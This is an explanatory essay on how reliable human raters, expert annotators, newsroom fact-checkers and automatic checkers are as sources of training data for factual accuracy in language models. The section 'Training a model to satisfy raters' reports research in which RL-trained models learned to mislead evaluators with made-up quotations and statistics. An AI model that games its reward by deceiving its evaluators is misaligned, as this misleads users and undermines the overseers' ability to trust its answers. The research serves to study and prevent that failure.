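A label that marks an answer as checked is only as reliable as the checking. Developers pay some experts to write answers or correct a model's drafts, and the model learns to reproduce their words in SFT. They pay others to judge answers the model has written, and use the judgements for preference training or to train a reward model. A writer's mistake adds one false sentence to the training data, but when a rater accepts a wrong answer, training rewards whatever made it look right, which is often its style.

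### What expert writers add

The direct test would be to have experts, crowd workers and a model answer the same questions at the same length, train a copy of one base model on each set of answers, and count each copy's false claims. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *FLAME* came closest, and found that training a model on human answers made its biographies less accurate than training it on its own answers did. The human writers weren't specialists, and specialists would probably have included even more details that the model couldn't supply.

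Other comparisons vary the questions rather than the answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compared instructions that people had typed into chatbots with instructions that a model had invented. In the two cleanest comparisons, the datasets were the same size and the same model wrote the answers to both. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general answer quality, models trained on the human instructions scored 6.20 against 5.61 in one comparison and 6.50 against 5.82 in the other. The people weren't experts, though, and MT-Bench doesn't test factual accuracy.

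*Eye of Judgement* (2025) compared 2,100 instructions that experts wrote in Russian with instructions from language models, and found the models' versions more repetitive and poorer in structure and expression. The project couldn't use the experts' text for training, so it doesn't show how much these differences would affect a trained model.

These results suggest that an expert's choice of question may matter as much as the answer. If Joshi and colleagues are right that verified answers help most where unreliable writers often go wrong, someone has to identify those topics. A pharmacist who hears the same mistaken belief every week can do that better than most people.

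### Learning which annotators to trust

Developers also need to know which of their experts are reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, found a way to estimate this during fine-tuning from nothing but a record of who gave which label. Their method assumes that annotator *i* follows the right answer with probability β_i and otherwise picks at random from the *K* possible labels. If the model itself gives label *y* a probability of *P*_θ(*y*), the chance that this annotator chooses *y* is

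$$\Pr(\text{annotator } i \text{ chooses } y) = (1-\beta_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K} \;+\; \beta_i \cdot P_\theta(y)$$

Training adjusts the model and every β_i together. Suppose the model gives a comment a 10% chance of being a personal attack, and an annotator labels it an attack. If the annotator's β is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of 14%. If β is 0.1, the probability is 46%, because the formula treats a careless annotator's labels as mostly random guesses. With the lower β, the label pushes the model's prediction upward only about a thirtieth as strongly.

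Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this method on real crowd labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. The method beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. But they had built each pool of annotators from the best and the worst available, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary workforce. Their models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters. In simulations with three annotators, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 setups, by 5.0 points on average.

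REALM applies only to tasks with a fixed set of labels. A careless annotator can pick at random between "attack" and "not an attack", but someone writing about the Marrowby bridge has no fixed list of sentences to pick from. Claim-level checking uses fixed labels such as "supported", "contradicted" and "no evidence found", so a developer could use REALM to estimate how reliable each fact-checker is, though nobody seems to have tried this. The method estimates reliability only from how well an annotator's labels fit the pattern in the rest, so an expert who corrects a mistake that everyone else makes could look unreliable.

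### What raters notice

The best-known evidence on raters is from 2023. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways, with planted errors in most of them. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or called a tie. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the expected score of an answer with a lead of *d* points is

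$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |

Crowd workers preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one. The long answer's 55-point lead means it would be expected to win about 58% of the time with crowd workers, counting a tie as half a win, compared with about 31% with experts.

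Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowd raters still scored short answers with major errors about the same as short correct ones (955 and 963), while experts scored them 787 and 1040. Yet even on accuracy alone, the experts rated long answers with one minor error (1090) above short correct ones. Asking about accuracy separately improved GPT-4's ratings most. Its overall verdicts had favored long answers with several minor errors over short correct ones, but on accuracy it rated the short correct answers higher, at 1158 to 993.

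These "experts" were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, not specialists in the subjects or trained fact-checkers. They judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. The study is evidence that careful readers judge better than hurried ones, but it is weaker evidence that professional knowledge matters.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked answers that contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

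| Instruction to the model | Answers with an error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of the actual order. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their own figures are rough, but the gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance in sampling. Technical vocabulary, another part of an authoritative style, had little effect on how many errors the crowd reported.

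Other raters gave the same answers a single overall score, which rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In an earlier round of the study, a refusal lowered the overall score much more than a factual error did. Crowd workers in that round also reported more factual errors in human-written reference texts (8.3%) than in the output of any of the four models (4.2% to 6.9%). A developer who used their judgments to choose training text would have rejected the human writing before any model's output.

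### Training a model to satisfy raters

A model trained to win approval can learn to win it without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it by RL against a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments. In another version of this task, the reward model instead imitated the general preferences of people using a public chatbot-comparison site. In the second task, programming, they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on simple tests.

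New evaluators then judged the models' output from before and after this training. Those who judged the arguments were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per question, and received double pay for a correct verdict. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

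| Task and source of reward | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. They already invented evidence on the reading questions before training, but afterward their inventions were more convincing. One model argued for a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. This is an authoritative style in the sense used here, although nobody had asked the models for it.

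Choosing between two options, the evaluators were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time before RL, not much better than guessing. After RL with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The people who made those judgements had no time limit, and the model still learned to mislead, although more time would surely have helped the evaluators. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled evaluators far less often.

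Better raters therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even perfect labels may not be enough. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on examples that a fact-checker had labelled correctly, and it still learned to overrate unfamiliar claims.

### Who is right when people and automatic checkers disagree

The studies above used amateurs or researchers as raters. More recent work has found that better-qualified raters often disagree with each other, and that an automatic checker is frequently right when it contradicts them.

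*NewsBench* (2026) had experts judge claims in AI news reporting. Agreement was low, partly because many claims have no clear answer. For example, experts could reasonably differ over how many states must openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit before a report can say "most states" do. Fact-checkers in the project's top tier settled the final labels. An AI judge was more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it rejected them. The fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One report, for instance, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Because the 60% includes both clear errors and debatable claims, it shows that the experts had passed over many claims worth a second look,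 but not that the judge was more accurate than the experts.

Results for medical text are similar. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) sent 834 sections for a second review, mostly because annotators had disagreed or because GPT-5 had reported an error that they had not. For 389 of the sections, GPT-5's report was the only reason. Reviewers found an error in most of the 834, but the 834 include sections on which the annotators had already disagreed.

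In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) give the clearest count of whether people or language models were right when their labels differed. They took 640 examples from four public datasets in which people had labelled whether one text is consistent with another, and had a group of language models label them again. Wherever the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label.

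| Type of text | Labels that the models disputed | Labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Claims with evidence | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These figures imply that the models were right in a little under half of the disputes. When they were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two thirds. The true error rates could be higher, because nobody rechecked labels that the models accepted.

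Discussion mattered as well as expertise. The two researchers' agreement on the disputed examples, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they compared notes. Minimally qualified crowd workers scored 0.07 on a broader sample and about zero on the disputed part of it. GPT-4 scored 0.71 across four different prompts, but this only shows that its verdicts were consistent, and they could still be wrong.

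Nahum and colleagues also measured how label errors affect training. They fine-tuned a small fact-checking model after reversing the labels that the language models most confidently disputed. This improved the model's performance by up to 4%, while reversing labels at random did not help. The fact-checking model classifies text, so this is weak evidence about models that write text.

A model's consistency can still help decide which sentences experts should label. In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 in three different ways whether sentences from political speeches contained a checkable fact. Its labels were more accurate than those of individual experts on the roughly half of sentences where all three approaches agreed, and less accurate on the rest. Classifiers trained on the consistent labels did about as well as those trained on expert labels, so the experts' time was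 best spent on the sentences where the approaches disagreed.

Automatic checkers do better when they can search for evidence. SAFE, a 2024 checker that looks up each claim on the web, sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI annotators similar tools, and they matched the reference judgements on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that the humans did worse because of fatigue and time limits. But changing GPT-4o's instructions, without adding any tools, also raised its agreement with the reference from 63% to 78%.

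*DeepFact* (2026) concluded that even domain experts are unreliable when they label claims in long AI-written research reports. It therefore lets any person or machine challenge a label, and the label changes if the challenger has stronger evidence. For training text, this would mean storing the evidence along with the verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) did so for 1,913 claims, recording the web address and passage behind each judgement. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims from the same passages, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. That is far higher than in most of these studies, but the new annotators were given the evidence, and finding it is usually the harder part.

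### Checking as paid work

Companies that hire people for this work often look for journalists. According to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), reporters on the platform Outlier earned about $17 to $35 an hour for grading chatbot answers. They said the work involved a lot of fact-checking, and many compared it to spot-checking a story, focusing on names, figures and stated facts. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, was changing the job title in its advertisements from "fact checker" to "AI trainer". Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that by October 2026, brokers such as Mercor and Surge were offering specialists, including journalists, up to $150 an hour.

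Journalists hired to train AI models can do very different amounts of verification. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan describes tracing how xAI's chatbot Grok had arrived at its answers and correcting made-up facts. Darius Osborne, who labelled AI-generated videos for Meta, felt that the job used no journalism skills. In both cases, the developer could truthfully say that journalists had helped to train the model.

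Raters often have little time to check facts. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian passage about a rater of Google's Gemini models who at first had 30 minutes for each task. The limit later fell to 15 minutes, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. The scientific paragraphs in SciFactCheck contained 25 to 30 claims in 200 words. Even at half that density, she would have had less than half a minute for each claim.

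Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies had dismissed multiple contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to complete their tasks. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These are anonymous accounts from a handful of people, and some of the projects employ more than ten thousand, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But they are enough to show that paying a person to check a text doesn't guarantee that a person checked it.

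In the audits that Cox describes, reviewers look mainly for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid detection software because it is unreliable. Because reviewers are judging style and speed, a contractor who typed a confident answer from memory might pass, while one who verified every fact and then had a chatbot tidy the prose would break the rules. Ordinary attention checks don't reliably show whether workers catch factual errors either. In the first round of Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers passed these checks more than 97% of the time, yet workers recruited in much the same way later reported only a fraction of the factual errors that the researchers found.

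The developer could audit the checking more directly by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many each contractor corrects. Someone who catches 30 out of 40 probably misses about a quarter of similar errors, so a draft in which 8% of claims are false would still have about 2% false after they checked it. The planted errors would have to be as plausible as real ones and written in the same assured tone, because raters in these studies missed errors of that kind most often.

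## How newsrooms verify facts, and what could be used as training data

At magazines with checking departments, checkers record where each fact came from. These records let the magazine tell whether a contractor wrote a sentence from memory or researched it in an archive, even when the wording is the same. They contain much of what a model would need to learn to check facts itself, but almost none of this information appears in the published article.

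### Checking before publication

A magazine checker usually starts with a draft that the writer and editor have already agreed on. Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025) describes the paper-based process at the magazine Shape. Each verifiable fact or quotation in the draft was numbered to match a list of sources, such as printed studies and people to phone. The checker called these people and read the facts back to them, starting with the spelling of their names. In an account from The Atlantic (2024), a checker first asks what the author is most worried about. The checker then underlines every fact in red pencil, flags legal risks for triple-checking, and puts a check mark through each fact after confirming it.

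Some researchers also score models claim by claim, but they usually compare every claim with the same reference source. A magazine checker has to decide what would count as evidence for each one. *Sourcing and Record Keeping*, a guide for fact-checkers, recommends primary sources, meaning first-hand evidence such as interview recordings, court transcripts and company documents. It warns that these can still be false, since people don't always tell the truth in their diaries. A checker who can find only secondary sources needs at least three, and several newspaper articles based on one news agency's story count as one.

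That last rule is needed because sources that copy the same report repeat the same errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites an earlier study by Barbara Baerns, which found that about 90% of the news from agencies was correct, but that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest instead of correcting them. If three newspapers each got 10% of stories wrong independently, all three would be wrong about the same story one time in a thousand, compared with one time in ten if they all copied the agency.

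McIntosh (2025), who heads The New Yorker's thirty-person checking department, describes its work in *Trust is a fragile plant*. Checkers contact every person and organisation mentioned in a story unless there is a good reason not to. They want to know the basis for each statement, which might be years of study or a third-hand rumour. A source's value depends mostly on what information the source has access to and how good that information is. Checkers also have to consider a source's interests, even when the source is a government, because official figures can conceal motives.

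The checker then decides what the magazine can print. Some claims can stand as fact, while others need an attribution ("according to…"), a conflicting account beside them, or a tone that leaves room for doubt. Checkers typically cut a statement that nobody can verify.

Mariam Elba, who led the fact-checking desk at The Intercept, wrote a guide for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that gives checkers three questions for doubtful cases. Are we confident that the statement is true? Would our evidence convince a sceptic? Can we imagine a realistic situation in which new evidence forces us to publish a correction? If the answers aren't satisfactory, the checker looks for another source or suggests different wording. Elba adds that the most common errors checkers find come from journalists writing from memory. A language model without a search tool can only write from memory.

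Few newsrooms work to this standard. Full-time checkers are now rare, and reporters are often solely responsible for checking their own stories. Even a large fact-checking department can fail. McIntosh mentions Der Spiegel, whose research department had dozens of staff when a star reporter turned out to have invented many stories.

### Agencies and fact-checks of public claims

News agencies have less time to check facts. Reuters' *Standards & Values* treats a Reuters journalist or camera as generally the best source on an event they witnessed. For everything else, much of the checking is deciding what not to report. In The Baron's *Top editor denies Reuters has abandoned accuracy for speed* (2009), a senior Reuters editor said that the agency's journalists decline hundreds of times a day to run a story that local media are carrying, because it "smells wrong, is trivial, or both".

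Organisations such as PolitiFact do a different kind of fact-checking, in which they examine claims that politicians and others have already made in public, and publish a verdict. PolitiFact starts with whatever evidence the speaker can provide, then looks for earlier fact-checks that might lead to better sources. The IFCN, an international network of these organisations, uses outside assessors to judge whether its members are nonpartisan and open about their sources, funding, methods and corrections. Reuters' fact-checking unit meets the IFCN's standards.

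Published fact-checks normally set out their evidence and reasoning, which gives them an advantage over ordinary articles as training data. But some organisations drop a claim once they find it is accurate, so false claims make up a far larger share of their published verdicts than of politicians' speeches. A model trained only on these verdicts could learn that any claim under examination is probably false.

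### How accurate the result is

The largest surveys of newspaper accuracy rely on the people quoted in the stories. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, sent 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers to people who had been sources for them, and 68% replied. Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey with five Swiss newspapers and got a 50% response rate.

| Problem reported by the source | US stories | Swiss stories |
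|---|---|---|
| At least one factual error | 48% | 60% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |

The table of accuracy surveys that Stray reproduces gives a higher figure for the American papers, 61%. This figure seems to include stories that the sources considered misleading but factually correct.

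One error is enough to put a story in the top row, so the share of claims that are wrong is much lower than these rates. If a story contains 30 claims and errors occur independently, a 48% chance of at least one error means that about 2% of claims are wrong. The American sources also rated the factual errors as fairly minor, at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even without a magazine's checking, newspaper text is much more accurate than the biographies written by the small models in Becker and colleagues' experiments, where well over half the claims were unsupported.

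The sources are imperfect judges, though. They can catch errors only in what they know about, and they may count a difference of opinion as a mistake. An earlier study found that reporters often insisted the disputed stories were accurate. When Maier's respondents explained what had gone wrong, they blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in 26% of the flawed stories and false information from a source in 0.9%, but one would expect sources to blame reporters more than other sources. Still, a small Irish study suggests the overall error rate is about right. Its researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29.

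Few of these errors lead to a correction. Reuters' corrections policy, *Criteria 6.5*, requires journalists to correct mistakes openly and forbids them to bury a mistake in a later update. But according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, sources in Maier's research on American newspapers found 2,615 factual errors, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. Of the 130 sources who asked for a correction, only four got one. Slate puts the overall correction rate below 2%. A developer therefore can't assume that an uncorrected article is accurate.

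Fact-checking organisations usually agree about clear cases. In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between. In 2023, Sian Lee and colleagues compared 749 claims rated by both PolitiFact and Snopes. They found only one real conflict after allowing for differences between the rating scales. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about degree, such as whether a claim is "half true" or "mostly false". The organisations also read one another's work, so their agreement isn't fully independent. For training data, the evidence behind a verdict is probably more useful than the exact grade.

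### How checkers read a website

Subject knowledge doesn't make someone a good checker. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) gave 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates the same tasks on live websites. One task was to compare articles about bullying from two similarly named organisations of paediatricians. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians is a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task was to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. It belonged to a research institute set up by a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels.

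| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the breakaway group's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its first page, for those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Traced the wage site to the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to do so, for those who succeeded | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The checkers did better by reading less of the site. They opened new browser tabs almost at once to find what other people had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The historians were experts in evaluating documents, but an authoritative style still misled many of them. Most never looked into the organisation behind the bullying article, and judged its site only by what was on it. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the article's list of references, and one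 said that it gave the article "a kind of authoritative tone". Several of the references were real journal articles, while others led to news blogs, an online dictionary and an advocacy group.

The groups were small, and both tasks involved organisations whose websites revealed little about their background, so the tasks favoured people who check other sources. The historians might well have done better with historical letters. But a developer who hires specialists to check text from the web can't assume they have the habits of professional checkers.

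Wineburg and McGrew also recorded the steps participants took. One checker looked at the wage article for six seconds, then opened the site's "About" page and found the name of the institute. After three seconds on the institute's home page and a quick look at its description of itself, the checker searched for its name, skipped the first four results and opened a page that described the institute as a front for a public relations firm. The page also quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited and seen no sign that the institute had an office. The checker followed the citation to a radio report and searched the report for the institute's name. All this took a little over two minutes. A finished article might include only the conclusion that a public relations firm runs the site. A model trained on that sentence could learn the fact but would learn nothing about skipping four results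 or refusing to rely on the institute's account of itself.

### What a finished article leaves out

McIntosh writes that readers can often see fact-checkers' work in a story's hedges and denials, but that an elegant fix may hide it completely. Readers also can't tell whether a missing claim was deleted during checking, never looked into by the writer, or left out for lack of space.

This makes it very difficult to learn from articles when to withhold a claim. Suppose a draft contains ten claims, and the checker keeps seven, adds an attribution to one and cuts two. If the training data shows only the seven that the checker kept, a model can predict every decision it sees by always choosing "keep", with a loss of zero. It has no reason to consider the evidence. If the data shows all ten decisions, the best prediction that ignores the evidence has an average loss per decision of

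$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.80$$

A model that sees the evidence and uses it could bring this loss down, so training now pushes it to do so.

The training data needs to include the reasons for each decision, or a model can learn the wrong lesson. The stories that Reuters declined in 2009 would be poor training examples on their own, because journalists dropped some because they seemed suspect and others because they were trivial. Likewise, a model trained on examples of checkers cutting several architects' names, without the reasons, might learn to leave out architects.

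Including the evidence also helps with the problem Gao described, in which the model has to guess what the writer knew. If the council's minutes are in the prompt, the model has the same information as the writer. It can take the date from the minutes, so the answer no longer requires a fact the model hasn't learned.

### One paragraph, five kinds of training data

Suppose a writer's draft of a magazine article about the bridge reads: "The Marrowby bridge, designed by Edwin Harle, opened on 14 May 1931. It cost £48,000, and three workers died building it."

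The checker finds the opening date in the council's minutes. The minutes also contain a budget of £48,000, but the final accounts are missing. A local newspaper reported three deaths at the time, but the checker can't find an inquest to confirm the number. Harle's name appears in a 1974 guidebook and on two websites. Both websites copied the guidebook, which gives no source, so the three count as only one secondary source. The checker phones the county archive, which has no record of Harle.

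The published version reads: "The Marrowby bridge opened on 14 May 1931, according to the county council's minutes. The council had budgeted £48,000 for it. A local newspaper reported that three workers died during construction." Two months later, a reader sends a document showing that the budget also covered the approach road, and the magazine publishes a correction.

A developer could turn this work into several kinds of training example:

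| Record | Prompt | Target | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | A question about the bridge | The published paragraph | The facts and the style |
| Text with evidence | The question and the relevant source passages | The paragraph, with a passage cited for each claim | To claim no more than the evidence supports |
| Edited draft | The draft and everything the checker found | The checker's queries, and a decision on each claim with the reason | When to keep, reword, attribute or cut a claim |
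| Search record | A claim and the results so far | The next search, or a decision to stop | Where to look, and how much evidence is enough |
| Correction | The published paragraph and the reader's document | The corrected paragraph and a note explaining the change | To revise a claim when new evidence contradicts it |

Training on the finished text alone has all the problems described in earlier sections, and the model can learn to cite council minutes it has never seen.

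The text with evidence avoids this only if the evidence comes before the answer. If the training answer gives the date and then quotes the minutes, the model has to produce the date from memory and then a quotation to match, which gives it practice at inventing references. The source passages should also include some that don't answer the question. Otherwise, the model could learn to treat any passage as enough to support an answer.

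The edited draft is the only one of the five that directly shows a claim being withheld, but it also contains the claim that the checker rejected. A model trained to reproduce the whole record would learn to write that Harle designed the bridge. Developers already leave the prompt's words out of the loss, and they could leave out the rejected claim too, so that the model is trained to produce only the checker's response to it.

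Failed searches in the record matter as much as successful ones, because an example that showed only productive searches would make every search look likely to succeed. The checker gave up on Harle only after tracing three mentions to one guidebook and phoning the archive. These records are useful mainly for a model that can search. A model without a search tool might learn to make a new kind of false statement by writing that it had consulted an archive.

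The correction could also be used in preference training, with the corrected paragraph preferred over the original. This would be a good pair because the two versions differ in substance but hardly at all in style. But newspapers publish few corrections, and the errors that people report are probably not typical.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on a newsroom's checking records, so this comparison rests on reasoning. It suggests that a model can learn least about checking from the polished text that publishers sell, even though that text is usually valued most.

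### Models trained to show their evidence

Researchers have trained models on simpler search records since 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave people a text-only web browser to answer questions with, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The browser recorded each search, click and quotation. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations, so it learned to search, click and quote in the same way, then write an answer from the passages it had quoted. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on them.

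The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to choose one. Human judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to those of a model that had only imitated the demonstrations 68% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The demonstrations taught the model to search and quote, and choosing among many attempts improved its answers considerably. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, and that a more capable model might pick whichever sources people found convincing.

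In 2022, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described DeepMind's GopherCite in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*. GopherCite supported each answer with a quotation that was guaranteed to be word for word from a document it had retrieved. Human raters found the answer plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least likely to answer well, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

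A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was real and matched the answer, but a magazine fact-checker would have asked what kind of source it was. GopherCite's training rewarded it for finding support and didn't teach it to weigh a source's interests.

More recent research agents run many searches before answering. Their developers often start with supervised fine-tuning on search records, usually produced by other models rather than people. For WebDancer (2025), researchers at Alibaba collected search records from stronger models, kept those that led to correct answers, fine-tuned a model on them and then used reinforcement learning. They left the retrieved web pages out of the loss, so the model learned to search but was not trained to generate the pages' text. OpenScholar,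 which answers scientific questions from a large store of papers, used training data that is closer to an edited draft. Its developers had a model write an answer, criticise it, look for more papers and revise it, then trained a smaller model on these steps and the final answers.

Keeping only the records that end in a correct answer removes the cases in which a careful search finds nothing and the right response is to say so. Finished articles also leave these cases out.

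Habits learned with a search tool may not help much without one. In the comparison of scientific models by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, OpenScholar seems to have worked without its store of papers, and it did slightly worse than the general-purpose model it came from. This is only one model on one test with an unreliable automatic check, but the result makes sense, because a model that has learned to write from the passages in front of it has to write from memory when there are none.

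### The market for reporting notes

Publishers have so far mostly sold finished work. Reuters, for example, sells its stories to AI companies, and its reporters now want a share of the money (Shah, 2026, *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies*). But at least one company has started asking for material beyond the finished work.

In October 2026, the reporter Jules Roscoe described an offer from Handshake in Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes*. Handshake is a job-search platform that also recruits people to train AI models and works with eight AI labs. It offered $1,000 for each complete file behind a single story, with a minimum of fifty documents per file. The file would include the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, source documents, successive drafts, the editor's markup, the published article and any correction. Handshake called the progression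 from draft to correction "the single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us".

That is at most $20 a document. The same article mentions an advertisement offering journalists up to $110 an hour to evaluate AI output. At that rate, $1,000 would pay for about nine hours of work, while an investigative story can take months.

Handshake said in its message that the documents would test how well AI handles real professional work, and didn't mention training. The difference matters because a developer who trained a model on the files could no longer use them to test it fairly. Roscoe saw no ethical reason to accept, but agreed to a meeting out of curiosity.

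Consent is a harder problem for notes than for articles. Someone who talks to a reporter has agreed, at most, to appear in a story. The notes may contain off-the-record remarks or details that identify an unnamed source. At The New Yorker, writers share their emails and documents with the checkers, so the checking file can be as sensitive as the reporter's notebook. A reporter may have no right to sell such a file, either because the employer owns it or because the reporter promised confidentiality.

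The parts most valuable for training are also among the most dangerous. Elba's list of priorities for checkers begins with statements that disparage a person or organisation. When a checker cuts one, the draft still contains an accusation the magazine decided it couldn't support. Selling the draft would give that accusation to another company, and careless training could teach a model to repeat it.

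Removing names would protect some people, but it would also remove information that the checker used to judge the source. A developer could replace a name with a description, such as "a former employee who attended the meeting and is suing the company". The model could then still weigh the source's access and interests, although in a small organisation the description might identify the person. Council minutes and other public records raise fewer of these problems, so a newsroom could begin with stories that rely on them. It could also pay checkers to produce new records for training, with sources who know from the start how their words will be used.

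## Rewarding checked claims instead of imitating checked text

The magazine's checker corrected a writer's mistake by cutting Edwin Harle from the paragraph about the Marrowby bridge. A language model makes different mistakes, which a record of the checker's work doesn't cover. Developers can target those mistakes by having the model write the draft. A checker, usually a second model with access to source documents, then scores the claims, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

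In SFT, the target "14 May 1931" is the same whether the model can already recall the date or would have written 1913. With a reward, the training signal depends on what the model wrote. If three of its ten answers give 1931 and seven give 1913, training favours the three. If none gives 1931, an answer that leaves out the year will still score better than one with a wrong year. This kind of training therefore adds few facts and mostly changes which claims the model makes, which is close to the careful habit that models learn poorly from finished text.

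### Preference pairs from a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, worked out the basic recipe. Llama 1, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They scored each biography with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the reference source. Ten biographies make 45 possible pairs, and the one with the higher score in each pair became the preferred answer *y*_w, the other the rejected answer *y*_l. Preference training (DPO) then lowers this loss:

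$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

*P*_ref is the probability before this stage of training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred biography gains probability relative to the rejected one. Like the SFT loss, the formula has no term for truth, so truth affects training only through the choice of *y*_w. A model of similar ability to the trained one wrote both biographies, so the preferred one rarely depends on facts the trained model doesn't know. In *FLAME*, where a search tool supplied the preferred details, the same kind of training made biographies much worse.

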